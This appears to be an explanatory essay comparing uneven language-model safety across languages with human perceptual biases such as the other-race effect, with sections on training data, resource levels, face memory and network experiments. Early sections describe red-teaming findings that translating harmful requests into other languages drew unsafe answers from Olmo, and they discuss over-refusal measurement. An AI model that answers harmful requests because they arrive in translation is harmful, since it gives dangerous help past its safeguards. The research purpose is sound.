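# Does exposure explain uneven AI safety across languages and cultures? A comparison with human perceptual bias

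## The question and the background it needs

People are better at recognising faces, voices and speech sounds from groups or languages they have met often. Psychologists have studied this pattern most closely in faces, where the tendency to do worse with faces from other racial groups is called the other-race effect. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also have uneven exposure. Most of their training text is in English, and so are most of the examples that teach them to refuse dangerous requests. The human findings might therefore predict in which languages, dialects and cultural settings models will answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. The exposure account, the claim that a learner is best at telling apart items of the kinds it has met most, connects the two cases.

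A shop assistant serves two customers from a group she rarely meets. A week later the police show her a photograph of one of them, and she mistakes it for the other. Her eyesight is fine, and she would probably have got it right if both customers had been from her own group. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on harmful requests. On one set of 200 requests, Olmo gave no unsafe answers in English, but it gave some when the researchers translated the requests. In both cases a skill seems to fail outside the range in which it was learned, but it is much less clear that it fails for the same reason. The shop assistant mixed up two people, whereas Olmo answered requests it should have refused, which can happen in several ways.

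### How developers make a language model

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model takes in a huge quantity of text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the ones before it. After each prediction the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. What counts as success is the average prediction error over the whole collection, and that average is a weighted sum over languages:

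L = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

Here each p is one language's share of the text and each L is the model's average error in that language. If a language has a tiny p, the model can be bad at it and the overall error L will hardly change. Training therefore does almost nothing directly to improve the model in that language, and whatever the model can do in it comes largely from what the language has in common with those that have more text.

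Languages have very unequal shares of training text. According to figures collected in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026), English makes up roughly 50 to 60% of web content, but about 92.65% of GPT-3's training text and nearly 90% of Claude 2's. These models are old, but newer figures are hard to find. *MEXA* (2024), a paper on evaluating English-centred models in other languages, notes that developers rarely document their language mixture in full. Meta did so for Llama 2, whose pretraining text was 89.70% English and 0.07% Ukrainian, or nearly 1,300 times as much English as Ukrainian. Only 27 languages had more than 0.005%.

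A pretrained model has learned to predict how text continues, a task that does not itself reward refusing to help with a poison recipe. Developers therefore need a second stage, post-training, to turn the model into an assistant. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. They may then show it pairs of answers and raise the probability of the better one, and after that use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is trained to favor those that score well. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

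Olmo is useful here because its makers publish nearly everything about it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1% of them from web pages. The developers used a language classifier to keep only web documents containing English, and they filtered their large collection of academic PDFs for English too. The pretraining data was therefore English by design, though some text in other languages will have slipped through, for example inside mixed-language documents.

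For the 32-billion-parameter "Think" version of Olmo, which reasons at length before it answers, the fine-tuning prompts number about 2.25 million. Three safety datasets supply some 86,000 of them. Another 97,000 or so come from Aya, a multilingual collection that Ettinger and colleagues list under a separate heading. The model therefore got safety examples and it got multilingual examples, but nothing in the listing suggests that many examples were both. Neuwinger and colleagues took prompts from one of the three safety datasets, WildGuardMix, for their own work and describe them as English. (The version they tested, Olmo 3.1 Instruct, grew out of the same pretrained base but has post-training data of its own.)

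Olmo is not unusual in this. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 papers and describes an English bias in both safety tests and safeguard models, the separate filters that screen requests and answers. It cites an earlier catalogue of safety datasets in which 78.5% were in English only. The reasons are partly practical. Finding and paying native speakers who are willing to write harmful requests takes time and money, and Neuwinger and colleagues add that a well-trained model is likely to refuse when a developer asks it to translate harmful requests into Zulu. Machine translation, where it does work, keeps the English references and so leaves out local harms.

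### Two kinds of exposure

Because training has two stages, "exposure" to a language can mean two things. Text exposure is the amount of text in that language that the model processed in pretraining. Safety exposure is the number of examples in that language used to teach the model what to refuse and what to answer.

A model's general exposure to language and its exposure to safety training both usually favour English, so they are easy to confuse. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, a 2023 paper on whose opinions a chat model reflects, describes a typical case. Most of the model's pretraining text was English, and North Americans supplied most of the human feedback, mainly in English. But that feedback trained the model to be helpful, while its harmlessness training came from a short list of written principles. Some of these encouraged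 it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. Knowing that a model's feedback was mostly English therefore does not tell us how much safety exposure it had in any language.

The skew can also vary by type of data. Nayeem and Rafiei call post-training another major source of linguistic exposure. They counted American and British forms of the same words in 21 public post-training datasets. American forms made up 76.17% of the total, but 86.86% in the data used to train models to prefer safe answers. The gap between languages could be far larger than this gap within English.

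*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, lists uneven pretraining coverage and scarce native-language preference data as separate causes of weak safety. Experiments can also separate the two. In *The Language Barrier* (2024), researchers translated English post-training data into other languages and trained on the translations, which increased safety exposure without changing the pretraining.

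The two shortages should do different damage. A model that has had plenty of text but few safety examples may write well enough to give a dangerous answer without having learned to withhold it. If it has had little text, it may not understand the request, and a muddled reply would be of little help to someone planning a poisoning. This distinction has no close human counterpart, because the shop assistant's everyday contact with people gives her both faces to look at and practice in telling them apart.

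### Refusals and the two error rates

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. It can be right or wrong, so researchers need two rates:

- The unsafe-answer rate is the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. Papers often call it the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate. If a model gives unsafe answers to 20 of 200 harmful requests, its rate is 10%.
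- The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses.

Either number is misleading on its own. A model that refused every request would have an unsafe-answer rate of zero but be useless. The unsafe-answer rate and the refusal rate also need not add up to 100%, because a reply can be neither a refusal nor unsafe. If a model misreads a request in Lao for explosives and talks about cooking, it has neither refused nor complied, and its reply counts as safe.

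The results of a safety test depend on the requests used. Red-teaming means testing a model with requests chosen to bring out unsafe answers, so it measures how often the model answers those requests unsafely, not how often it gives unsafe answers in ordinary use. The most useful requests for testing over-refusal are harmless ones that look harmful. Neuwinger and colleagues build theirs from templates. They take a harmful request, remove the words that make it harmful (the name of an illegal drug, say), translate the rest, and fill the gap with either a harmful or a harmless term. The two versions share nearly all their wording, so a model that responds only to the overall wording will get one of them wrong.

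### Resource levels

Developers seldom publish how much text their models got in each language, so researchers usually use resource level instead, meaning how much digital text and language technology exists for a language. The most common scale comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes, numbered 0 to 5. The classes are based on the number of Wikipedia pages in a language, which measures unlabelled text, and the number of datasets in two large catalogues, which measures labelled data (text or speech that people have annotated for some task).

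The last column of the table comes from Krasnodębska and colleagues, who applied the scale to the safety datasets in their review. For each class, it gives the share of those datasets that include at least one language from that class.

| Class | Examples | Languages | Speakers | What exists | Safety datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | virtually no text | 7.7% |
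| 1 | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion | some text, almost no labelled data | 20.5% |
| 2 | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million | a few labelled datasets | 28.2% |
| 3 | Indonesian, Ukrainian | 28 | 1.1 billion | a strong web presence, too little labelled data | 48.7% |
| 4 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion | much text, less labelled data than class 5 | 69.2% |
| 5 | English, German, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion | plenty of both | 89.7% |

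Resource level is not a headcount of speakers. Class 0 has a billion of them, spread over 88% of the languages.

The scale is a crude measure of exposure. It dates from 2020 and describes the data that exists in the world, which a developer may or may not have used. Ukrainian is in class 3, well above most of the world's languages, yet it made up only 0.07% of Llama 2's training text. German and Zulu are three classes apart, but Olmo's developers filtered for English, which removed most of the text in both. Olmo's remaining data probably still contains more German than Zulu, but the classes don't show how much more. They also don't measure safety exposure, except to the extent that people tend to write safety examples in languages that already have plenty of data.

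### The argument by analogy

The argument for expecting models to fail as people do has four steps, ending with the conclusion.

1. Exposure shapes human discrimination. People get better at telling apart the members of a group or the sounds of a language by meeting more of them. The evidence is in "How exposure shapes human recognition".
2. Neural networks learn in a relevantly similar way, so that uneven training leaves them with the same kind of uneven skill. "Experiments that control exposure in networks and people" covers the tests, which also bear on whether exposure is the cause in step 1.
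3. Safe behaviour depends on discrimination. To refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, a model has to tell them apart. "What the exposure account predicts about refusals" works out what failure would look like, and "Whether refusal is shared across languages inside the model" deals with the internal evidence.
4. So safety should follow exposure, and both kinds of error should be more common where training gave the model least. "Unsafe answers and over-refusals measured across languages" has the basic test. "Separating language from translation, prompts and judges" checks whether language is really behind the differences. The last two tests are in "Dialects and culturally specific requests" and "Whether later training makes up for missing exposure".

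Step 2 depends mostly on the word "relevantly". Some researchers already apply the psychology to networks that process sound. *The Learning Objective Governs Perceptual Narrowing* (2026) takes its central term from research on infants, who lose the ability to tell apart speech sounds they rarely hear. The study trained speech networks on English, French or Mandarin and scored each network on all three languages. This directly tests whether a network's hearing specializes as a baby's does. But it involves no requests or refusals, so it doesn't address step 3.

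Step 3 looks like the weakest part of the analogy. Recognising a face means picking out one individual among many similar ones, whereas refusing means sorting requests into two broad groups. The shop assistant who confuses her two customers can still see that both are adults. Similarly, a model with a poor grasp of Zulu might miss half the details of a request and still detect that it concerns a bomb. But some requests do depend on a detail. In the template pairs, a single phrase separates harmful from harmless, and a question about a local extremist group looks harmless to a model that has never encountered the group's name. A model may also tell harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly well and still be less ready to refuse in one language than in another.

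A request in Zulu has an English counterpart with the same meaning, but a face has no such counterpart in another racial group. If a model connects the two requests internally, it can apply what it learned about refusing in English to Zulu, with hardly any Zulu safety examples. How far models make this connection is an empirical question, and the more they make it, the less we can learn about their mistakes from the shop assistant's.

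## How exposure shapes human recognition

In 1971 Florida prosecutors charged five Black men with a murder in Tallahassee. No forensic evidence linked them to the scene, but five white eyewitnesses identified them. Courts had convicted two of the men by the time defence investigators found the three people who had committed the murder. The court had refused to let a psychologist testify about how well people recognise faces of another race, partly because there was so little research. John Brigham, a colleague who had helped him look for studies, went on to research the question for decades. *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) opens with this case. It is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 39 articles, with nearly 5,000 participants.

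### The face-memory test and the size of the effect

Most of those articles used the same test. Participants look at a series of faces, typically for about three seconds each. After a break, often of only a few minutes, they see the same faces mixed with new ones and say whether each is old or new. Calling an old face old is a hit, and calling a new face old is a false alarm.

As with refusals, one rate is misleading without the other, so psychologists combine the two into two other numbers:

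d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discrimination, d′, is how well a person tells old faces from new ones, and is zero for someone who is guessing. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the person needs before saying "old". Two witnesses can have the same d′ but very different values of c if one is more cautious than the other.

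Zhou, Burton and Jenkins (2021), in *Two Factors in Face Recognition*, gave the test to Black and White students in England. With strangers' faces, the students' hit rates were 68% for their own race and 63% for the other, and their false-alarm rates were 6% and 9%. These averages give a d′ of 0.47 − (−1.55) = 2.02 for own-race faces and 0.33 − (−1.34) = 1.67 for other-race faces. The researchers calculated d′ for each student before averaging, which gave 2.19 and 1.92. The students were worse at telling old faces from new when the faces were of the other race, but their criterion was practically the same, meaning they needed about as much evidence before saying "old".

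Meissner and Brigham pooled many such tests and found that the odds of recognising a face seen earlier were 1.4 times as high for own-race faces. The odds of a false alarm were 1.56 times as high for other-race faces. The average gap in discrimination was 0.82 standard deviations, which is large by psychology's usual standards and accounted for 15% of the variability. They also found a smaller shift in the criterion: people needed less evidence to say they had seen an other-race face before. This result is less secure because only six studies had calculated a criterion, so Meissner and Brigham estimated it for the others from average hit and false-alarm rates.

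Lee and Penrod conducted a new meta-analysis of 159 articles in 2022. *The Impact of Minority Status on the Cross-Race Effect*, by Töredi, Mansour and colleagues, reports that it covered 24,937 participants and 747 effect sizes and found a cross-race effect about as large as before. The effect had persisted despite decades of growing diversity.

Could the faces of some groups simply look more alike? Researchers who measured faces found no good evidence of that, but a particular set of photographs can still be harder than another. The way to rule this out is to show both sets of faces to both groups of people. If each group does better with its own, the difficulty of the photographs can't be the reason. Lee and Penrod found this full crossover in fewer than half the studies they checked for it, so the average effect is much more dependable than the effect for any one pair of groups. (Testing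 an English-trained model in Zulu is only half of such a design. The other half would be a model trained mostly on Zulu.)

The effect is also modest compared with that of knowing the person. Half the faces that Zhou and colleagues used belonged to celebrities. Whether a student already knew the face accounted for 33% of the variation in d′, and whether the student shared the person's race accounted for 3%. The students expected a difference in race to lower other participants' accuracy by about 14 percentage points, but the actual drop was four. Because the same photograph appeared in both halves of the test, the students may have partly remembered the picture rather than the face. Even so, previous exposure to a particular face seems to help recognition far more than exposure to many faces of the same race.

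### How much of the effect contact explains

If exposure causes the other-race effect, people with more contact with other races should show less of it. Across 207 statistical tests from 65 papers, Singh (2021) found an average correlation of −.148 between contact and the size of the effect. People with more contact did show a smaller effect, but contact accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Meissner and Brigham had found a similar correlation, −.13, twenty years earlier.

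The result depends a good deal on how researchers measured contact:

| How researchers established contact | Tests | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| They gave participants practice with other-race faces | 9 | −.382 | 14.6% |
| They compared groups or life histories, such as years spent in a country | 19 | −.185 | 3.4% |
| Walker and Hewstone questionnaire | 44 | −.167 | 2.8% |
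| Hancock and Rhodes questionnaire | 20 | −.137 | 1.9% |
| Questionnaires used only occasionally | 55 | −.126 | 1.6% |
| Social Experience Questionnaire | 60 | −.076 | 0.6% |

The top row is the best evidence for the exposure account because it covers the only studies in which researchers controlled who got the experience. But it is the smallest group, with nine tests. Participants in those studies also had to learn to tell individuals apart, which ordinary contact doesn't require.

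Even the 2% may be too high. Unpublished studies in Singh's collection had an average correlation of only −.056, not clearly different from zero, against −.174 for published ones. This gap is what we would expect if researchers who found no effect tended not to publish. When Singh used a standard method to fill in the studies that seemed to be missing, the overall correlation shrank to −.050, or 0.25% of the variation.

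Exposure could still be the main cause of the effect, even though contact correlates only weakly with it. The 2% describes how well contact predicts differences between people, and many participants in these studies had very little contact with other groups. Suppose everyone in a town gets between 94% and 97% of their experience of faces from their own group. Exposure could be the whole reason they recognise faces from other groups badly, yet the differences in exposure between neighbours would be too small to predict who does worse. Languages' shares of a model's training text differ far more than that, so if exposure matters for models, its effect should be easier to see.

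Measurement error is another problem. To get the size of a person's other-race effect, researchers usually subtract one noisy score from another, and the difference is noisier than either. Brigham and two colleagues tested the same people twice, two days apart. Scores on own-race faces correlated at .56 and scores on other-race faces at .44, but the difference between them correlated at only .21. Random error of this kind weakens any correlation according to a simple formula:

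observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the effect has a reliability of .21 and a contact questionnaire has, say, .80, the square root of their product is about .41. A true correlation of −.36 would then show up as −.148, so the raw correlation could be much weaker than the true one. Starting from a raw correlation of −.050, the same calculation gives a true correlation of just −.12. These figures are only illustrative, since .21 comes from a single study, and the formula doesn't correct for missing studies.

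People may also be poor judges of how much contact they have. *Real-life outgroup exposure, self-reported outgroup contact and the other-race effect* (Stelter, Simon and colleagues, 2023) therefore used people's locations to estimate whom they were likely to meet. Across six studies with 2,660 participants, the researchers used internet addresses to find each person's city, then postcodes and city districts, and finally phone tracking. In the tracking study, 109 White Germans in Hamburg carried an app for two weeks. Each person's score was the average share of residents with a Turkish migration history in the districts they visited, weighted by the time they spent in each. Someone who spent half the time in a district with 10% and half in one with none would score 5%.

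None of these measures predicted the size of the other-race effect, and questionnaires did little better. In the two largest studies, each with 1,079 people, four of 30 correlations between contact and the effect were statistically significant, compared with the one or two expected by chance. None was stronger than −.08.

The sample size makes the result hard to dismiss, but the location measures are indirect. Phone data show which district someone was in, not whether they looked at anybody, and two weeks of tracking cover little of a person's lifetime contact. A worse problem is that the tracking study's memory test was unreliable. When Stelter and colleagues compared two halves of the test, the reliability of the other-race effect was −.29. People who showed a large effect on one half tended, if anything, to show a small one on the other, so the test measured no stable differences between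 people that contact could explain. The two large studies are better evidence, and they suggest that living near people of another group does very little by itself.

### Mixed societies and minorities

Malaysians should have broad experience of faces from different groups, since about half the population is Malay, 24% Chinese and 7% Indian. Wong, Stephen and Keeble (2020), in *The Own-Race Bias for Face Recognition in a Multiracial Society*, tested students from all three groups along with British exchange students. They cropped the photographs to an oval that excluded the hair and ears. Chinese and Malay students still recognised faces from their own group better than those from most other groups, as did the British. The amount of contact that students reported with other groups didn't reliably predict the size of their own-race bias, and some correlations were in the opposite direction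 to the one expected.

These students showed the effect despite growing up in a mixed country, but their own social contact was less mixed than the population. On a scale from 1 to 5, Chinese students rated their contact with other Chinese people at 4.60 and with Malays, the majority, at 2.49. The Indian students, whose group is the smallest of the three, reported more contact with Chinese people than the Malay students did, and did significantly worse only with Chinese faces. That fits the exposure account, but the Indian faces in the set were unusually distinctive, and everyone found them fairly easy to recognize.

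When Wong and colleagues repeated the test with new participants and left in the hair and the outline of the face, they no longer found a significant other-race effect. The extra cues helped mostly with other-race faces. People who have had little practice with a group's eyes, noses and mouths can apparently rely on hair instead, though this works less well when someone's hair changes. A test may therefore fail to reveal a poorly practised skill if people can reach the right answer in an easier way.

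The exposure account also predicts that members of a small minority, who meet majority faces all the time at work and at school, should show little or no other-race effect for those faces. Töredi and colleagues checked this against the studies in Lee and Penrod's collection and a few newer ones. Among studies of Black participants who belonged to a minority and looked at White faces, 52% found an other-race effect and 48% did not. For Asian participants, the split was 59% to 41%. This tally is crude, since a small study can easily miss a real effect, but if people were simply worse with other races, we would expect nearly all the studies to find the effect.

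Some of the variation follows experience closely. Asian participants who had grown up in Australia or Canada recognised White and Asian faces about equally well, while more recent arrivals did better with Asian faces. (The section "Whether later training makes up for missing exposure" discusses whether childhood exposure has a special role.) In one South African study, Black and White participants each recognised faces of their own race better when the faces were South African, but not when they were American. Töredi and colleagues take this as support for a social explanation. Experience seems to explain it at least as easily, because the participants had spent their lives looking at South African faces rather than Black or White faces in general.

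Other results are harder to explain by exposure. In a 2021 American study, Asian participants recognised White faces as well as Asian ones even though they reported less contact with White people. Black participants in two of the studies by Stelter and colleagues were much better with White faces than with Black ones. But in one of these studies, White participants were also close to chance on the Black faces, so those photographs may simply have been difficult. Minorities also have more reason to pay attention to the majority, whose members are more often their bosses and police officers, so a smaller effect among minorities could come from greater experience or greater need.

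### Three explanations and the evidence for each

Psychologists disagree about why the other-race effect occurs, and most of the explanations fall into three groups.

The exposure account corresponds to the perceptual expertise account, which treats recognising faces as a skill like birdwatching, in which a person learns which details vary between individuals and gets better at noticing them. The details that separate one White face from another may not be the ones that separate Black faces, so practice with one group carries over only partly. Singh describes an experiment by Lebrecht and colleagues in which White participants practised telling individual Black or Asian faces apart. After five sessions, their disadvantage had shrunk for new faces from the group they had practised on. Everyday experience may have a similar effect. Meissner and Brigham cite a study in which White basketball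 fans recognised Black faces better than White people who didn't follow the sport. Most professional basketball players in America are Black, and fans have to tell them apart.

Daniel Levin proposed a second explanation, that people register the race of an other-race face as a feature, which leaves less attention for the details that identify the individual. This would explain why people name the race of other-race faces faster than that of own-race faces, even though they remember the other-race faces less well. In Levin's experiments, the people with the largest speed advantage also had the largest memory deficit. But expertise can also explain the speed. If a person's memory stores unfamiliar kinds of face close together, as the "face space" models in "Experiments that control exposure in networks and people" assume, the person will quickly place a new face in its group but find it hard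 to tell apart from similar faces.

Another possible explanation is that people make less effort to tell other-race faces apart. Bernstein and colleagues showed participants faces of their own race, labelling some as students at the participants' own school and others as students elsewhere. Participants remembered the supposed schoolmates better. They had the same amount of practice with both sets, so a lack of exposure can't explain the difference. Hugenberg and colleagues asked participants to concentrate on what distinguished one other-race face from another, and the other-race effect shrank or disappeared. The instructions didn't give participants more experience with other-race faces, so at least some of the usual deficit must come from how people use the skill they already have.

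Singh points out that all three explanations predict that contact will help. Contact gives people practice with other-race faces, makes those faces less novel, and gives people reasons to care about telling individuals apart. A correlation with contact, whether strong or weak, therefore can't show which explanation is right.

In *Covariation in the recognition of own-race and other-race faces*, Wang, Laming and Andrews (2022) tested whether people process own-race and other-race faces in fundamentally different ways. The researchers argued that if so, skill at recognising one kind of face should only weakly predict skill at recognising the other. They tested 70 Asian and 70 White students at a British university. In one task, the students judged whether two photographs showed the same man. In the other, they sorted 20 photographs into piles, one for each person, without knowing that there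 were only two people.

Both groups did better with faces of their own race, and students who did well with own-race faces tended to do well with other-race faces too. In the matching task, the correlations ranged from about .42 to .62. General ability or effort might explain this, so Wang and colleagues also analyzed pairs showing one person separately from pairs showing two. Students who were good at one kind of pair were not reliably good at the other, but those who were good at one kind with faces of one race tended to be good at that kind with faces of another. Someone who tried harder or saw better should have been good at both kinds. The students also spent no more time on own-race faces than on other-race faces. Zhou and colleagues had found the same in their memory test, where students chose how long to study each face.

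This counts against the idea that people switch to a different, cruder process for other races. It is weaker evidence against motivation as an explanation. If a lack of interest lowered everyone's scores on other-race faces by the same amount, the correlation would not change, because it doesn't depend on the averages. Time spent is also a rough measure of effort, since people can look at something without taking it in. Wang and colleagues allow that group bias could act at an earlier stage, because people who avoid another group get less practice with its faces. *A Meta-analytic Review of the Contact, Outgroup Ethnic-Nationality Effect and Prejudice Relationships* (Mac Donnell, 2023) reports results consistent with this. Across 54 studies with 8,418 participants, more prejudice was associated with both less contact and poorer recognition. But these are correlations, and they could as easily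 mean that contact reduces prejudice.

The saying "they all look alike" describes only one of the two errors people made in the sorting task. The correct answer was two piles. White students made 5.8 piles on average for White faces and 7.5 for Asian faces, while Asian students made 5.3 for Asian faces and 6.5 for White faces. With other-race faces, students more often split photos of one man into several piles, and they also more often put different men in the same pile. People with less experience of a group make both kinds of error, and if the parallel with models holds, models with less experience of a group should too.

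### What this means for a language model

A language model has had unequal exposure to languages and cultures, so it could share whatever part of the human effect comes from perceptual expertise. But it doesn't belong to a school or neighbourhood, and it has no obvious reason to care less about people who write in Zulu. If motivation produces much of the human effect, exposure alone would cause a gap smaller than 0.82 standard deviations, and the part caused by motivation gives no reason to expect a similar gap in a model.

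A model's closest equivalent to motivation is probably the way its developers score it during training. People can have equal experience of two sets of faces but less reason to attend to one, as Bernstein's participants did. In ordinary pretraining, experience and incentive go together, because a language's share of the text determines both how often it appears in training and how much it counts towards the average error. Safety training can separate them, since developers may reward correct refusals in English and never check them in Lao.

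Attention to category has a more plausible counterpart in models. A model can presumably detect that a request is in an unusual language, and this could affect its answer independently of the request's content. Experiments on models would have to test whether it does. The human studies show only that this kind of interference is possible, and expertise may explain their results instead.

### Speech sounds and faces in infancy

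Babies are useful for studying how exposure affects recognition because they are unlikely to ignore people based on social standing. They also start with very little experience, so researchers can track how their recognition changes as they gain more.

In a classic 1984 paper, Janet Werker and Richard Tees reported that most babies from English-speaking homes could hear the difference between two Hindi "t" sounds at six to eight months, but few could at ten to twelve months. English-speaking adults also tend to confuse these sounds. The babies had learned to turn their heads towards a toy when a repeated sound changed, which showed whether they heard the difference. Babies growing up with Hindi kept the ability. This loss is called perceptual narrowing, and the speech-network study in the previous section tested for it in machines.

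Face recognition seems to follow a similar timetable. Olivier Pascalis and colleagues found in 2002 that six-month-olds could tell apart both individual monkeys and individual people, while nine-month-olds and adults could tell apart only people. In a 2007 study by David Kelly and colleagues, White British babies could distinguish faces within all four racial groups tested at three months, within two at six months, and only within their own group at nine months. A preference for familiar groups may start before this narrowing. Wong and colleagues cite evidence that three-month-olds, but not newborns, prefer looking at own-race faces. Attention may therefore play a part even at this age, though babies can only have learned the preference from the faces around them.

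Patricia Kuhl and colleagues found in 1992 that babies in the United States and Sweden already responded differently to vowels at six months, earlier than Werker and Tees had seen for consonants. Experience had made some distinctions harder. Each group was less likely to notice small variations around a typical vowel of its own language than around a typical vowel of the other. That makes sense for a listener, since two speakers' versions of the same vowel are never quite identical and the difference rarely matters. The simple exposure account, that more exposure brings better discrimination, is therefore wrong for speech. Exposure improves discrimination between things the learner needs to keep apart, but it can reduce discrimination between things that count as the same.

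Babies don't lose the ability to hear every unfamiliar vowel contrast. In 1996, Linda Polka and Ocke-Schwen Bohn tested English-learning and German-learning babies on one vowel contrast from each language. Both groups did about equally well on both contrasts, and the older babies did no worse than the younger ones. Some differences are apparently clear enough that babies can still hear them without practice, so exposure should matter most for subtle ones.

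Bilingual babies divide their listening between two languages, so they hear less of each than a child with one. Laura Bosch and Núria Sebastián-Gallés tested babies on a pair of "e" vowels that Catalan distinguishes and Spanish does not. At four months, all the babies could tell the vowels apart. At eight months, babies who heard only Catalan still could, but Spanish-only and bilingual babies failed the test. The bilingual babies passed at twelve months. A later experiment from the same research group tracked where babies looked in anticipation and found that bilingual eight-month-olds could hear the difference, so their earlier failure was not good evidence that reduced exposure had delayed the skill. The first method relied on babies reacting to a change with surprise, and children who hear many words in two similar versions may not find the change surprising. Similarly, a model that doesn't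 refuse a harmful request may still be able to distinguish it from a harmless one.

### Voices in an unfamiliar language

People also find it harder to recognise who is speaking when they don't know the language being spoken. This language familiarity effect is closer to the case of language models than face recognition is, because it involves an unfamiliar language. Researchers disagree about whether the difficulty comes from not understanding the words or from a lack of practice with the language's sounds.

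In 2011, Tyler Perrachione and colleagues argued that recognizing voices depends partly on linguistic ability. English speakers learned to match English and Mandarin voices to cartoon characters. Typical readers did much better with the English voices, but people with dyslexia, who often have trouble processing the sounds of words, did no better in English than in Mandarin. The participants with dyslexia had heard English all their lives and understood it, so neither exposure nor understanding was enough to give them the usual advantage. They seemed to lack the precise knowledge of English sounds that makes a speaker's quirks stand out.

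Other evidence suggests that people can tell voices apart better in a familiar language even when they don't understand the words. Elizabeth Johnson and colleagues reported, also in 2011, that seven-month-old Dutch babies noticed when a new person began speaking in Dutch, but not in Italian or Japanese. Babies that age understand very few words. In 2014 David Fleming and colleagues played recordings backwards, which makes the words unintelligible but preserves much of the sound. English and Mandarin speakers rated how different the two voices in each pair sounded, and each group heard larger differences between speakers of its own language.

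That last result may not be robust. When Perrachione and two colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2019, with English and Mandarin played forwards and backwards, the listeners' own language made very little difference to their ratings of how different two voices sounded. The ratings depended mainly on which language the speakers were using. But the advantage of a familiar language has been easier to find when listeners have to learn to recognise voices. The results from babies remain the best evidence that this advantage can arise without comprehension. The dyslexia study suggests that how well listeners have learned the sounds matters more than how often they have heard them.

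## Experiments that control exposure in networks and people

Researchers can't control every face a child sees, so most of the human evidence compares people whose lives also differ in other ways. They can, however, choose every face in a neural network's training set. A network has no social motives, so if it still does worse with kinds of faces that were rare in its training, exposure can produce the effect without such motives.

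### Faces as points in a space

In 1991 the psychologist Tim Valentine proposed a model called face space, which explains how exposure could do this. Each face is a point, and the distance between two points is how different the faces look to the observer. The dimensions are the features the observer uses to tell people apart. Valentine didn't specify these features, which could be as broad as age or as narrow as the distance between the eyes and the mouth. *Face Adaptation and Face Priming as Tools for Getting Insights* cites a computer-modelling estimate of 15 to 22 dimensions, though other researchers think there are many more.

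Two dimensions are enough to show the idea:

distance = √(w₁a² + w₂b²)

Here a and b are the differences between two faces on two features, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights the observer gives those features. Suppose a woman grows up among people who differ mainly on the first feature. She learns to rely on it, and her weights are 1 and 0.1. Two people from her own group differ by 4 on the first feature and by 1 on the second, so they are about 4.0 apart in her face space. Two people from another group differ by 1 on the first feature and by 4 on the second. They are physically as different as the first pair, but only 1.6 apart in her face space.

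If her memory of a face drifts one unit towards the other face in the pair, it is still closer to the right person in the first pair, but in the second it has passed the halfway point and she mistakes one person for the other. In this model, faces of a familiar kind are spread out across the space, while faces of an unfamiliar kind are bunched together and so are easy to confuse.

The evidence that people's face spaces look like this is mixed. In *Revealing the neural representations underlying other-race face perception* (2025), 20 East Asian and 20 White participants in Toronto looked at 60 faces while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers used a computer program to identify, from the recordings, which of two faces a person had been looking at. The more often it succeeded, the further apart they placed the two faces. Own-race faces were further apart, as Valentine's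 model predicts, but only by 2.78% for the East Asian participants and 1.44% for the White ones.

In *Differences between the perception and the recognition of cross-race faces*, Töredi, Mah and colleagues (2025) asked Black, White and Chinese participants to pick out the faces in a grid that looked most like a given face, then built face spaces from their choices. Other-race faces came out further apart than own-race faces, the opposite of the prediction, but the difference was tiny and could have been due to chance. In a second experiment, White participants remembered White faces better than Chinese faces but did not see the White faces as more different from one another. Töredi and colleagues suggest that some of the trouble recognizing other-race faces may arise in memory rather than perception. If so, face space can't fully explain that trouble in people.

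### Networks retrained on different faces

Researchers can measure a network's face space more directly, because the network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists is easy to calculate. In *Multidimensional Face Representation in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Tian, Xie and colleagues (2021) studied VGG-Face, a widely used face recognition network trained on photographs of 2,622 people. Among the people whose photographs the researchers could still download, 87.2% were White, 9.7% Black and 2.3% Asian.

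The researchers tested the network on 300 new people, 100 each from the White, Asian and Black groups. They kept its earlier layers fixed and trained only a new final layer, which matches each face to an identity. Everyone had the same number of photographs at this stage, so this training did not favour any group. The network identified 77.6% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 0.33% for guessing. It did better with White people than with Asian people by 0.545 standard deviations. It also did better with White people than with Black people, by 0.353 standard deviations, but this difference was just short of statistical significance.

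White people's photographs might simply have been easier, so Tian and colleagues also retrained the network in three versions. One training set had 304 White people, another had 304 Asian people, and the third had 152 of each. They repeated this with different training objectives, including two that other researchers had designed to cope with unbalanced data (focal loss and ArcFace). The table gives the gap between the two groups in standard deviations. (The paper labels these figures d′, but they are ordinary effect sizes, not the measure of discrimination defined earlier.)

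| Training faces | Better identified | Standard objective | Focal loss | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All White | White | 0.562 | 0.617 | 0.486 |
| All Asian | Asian | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.296 |
| Half and half | no significant difference | 0.161 | 0.132 | not reported |

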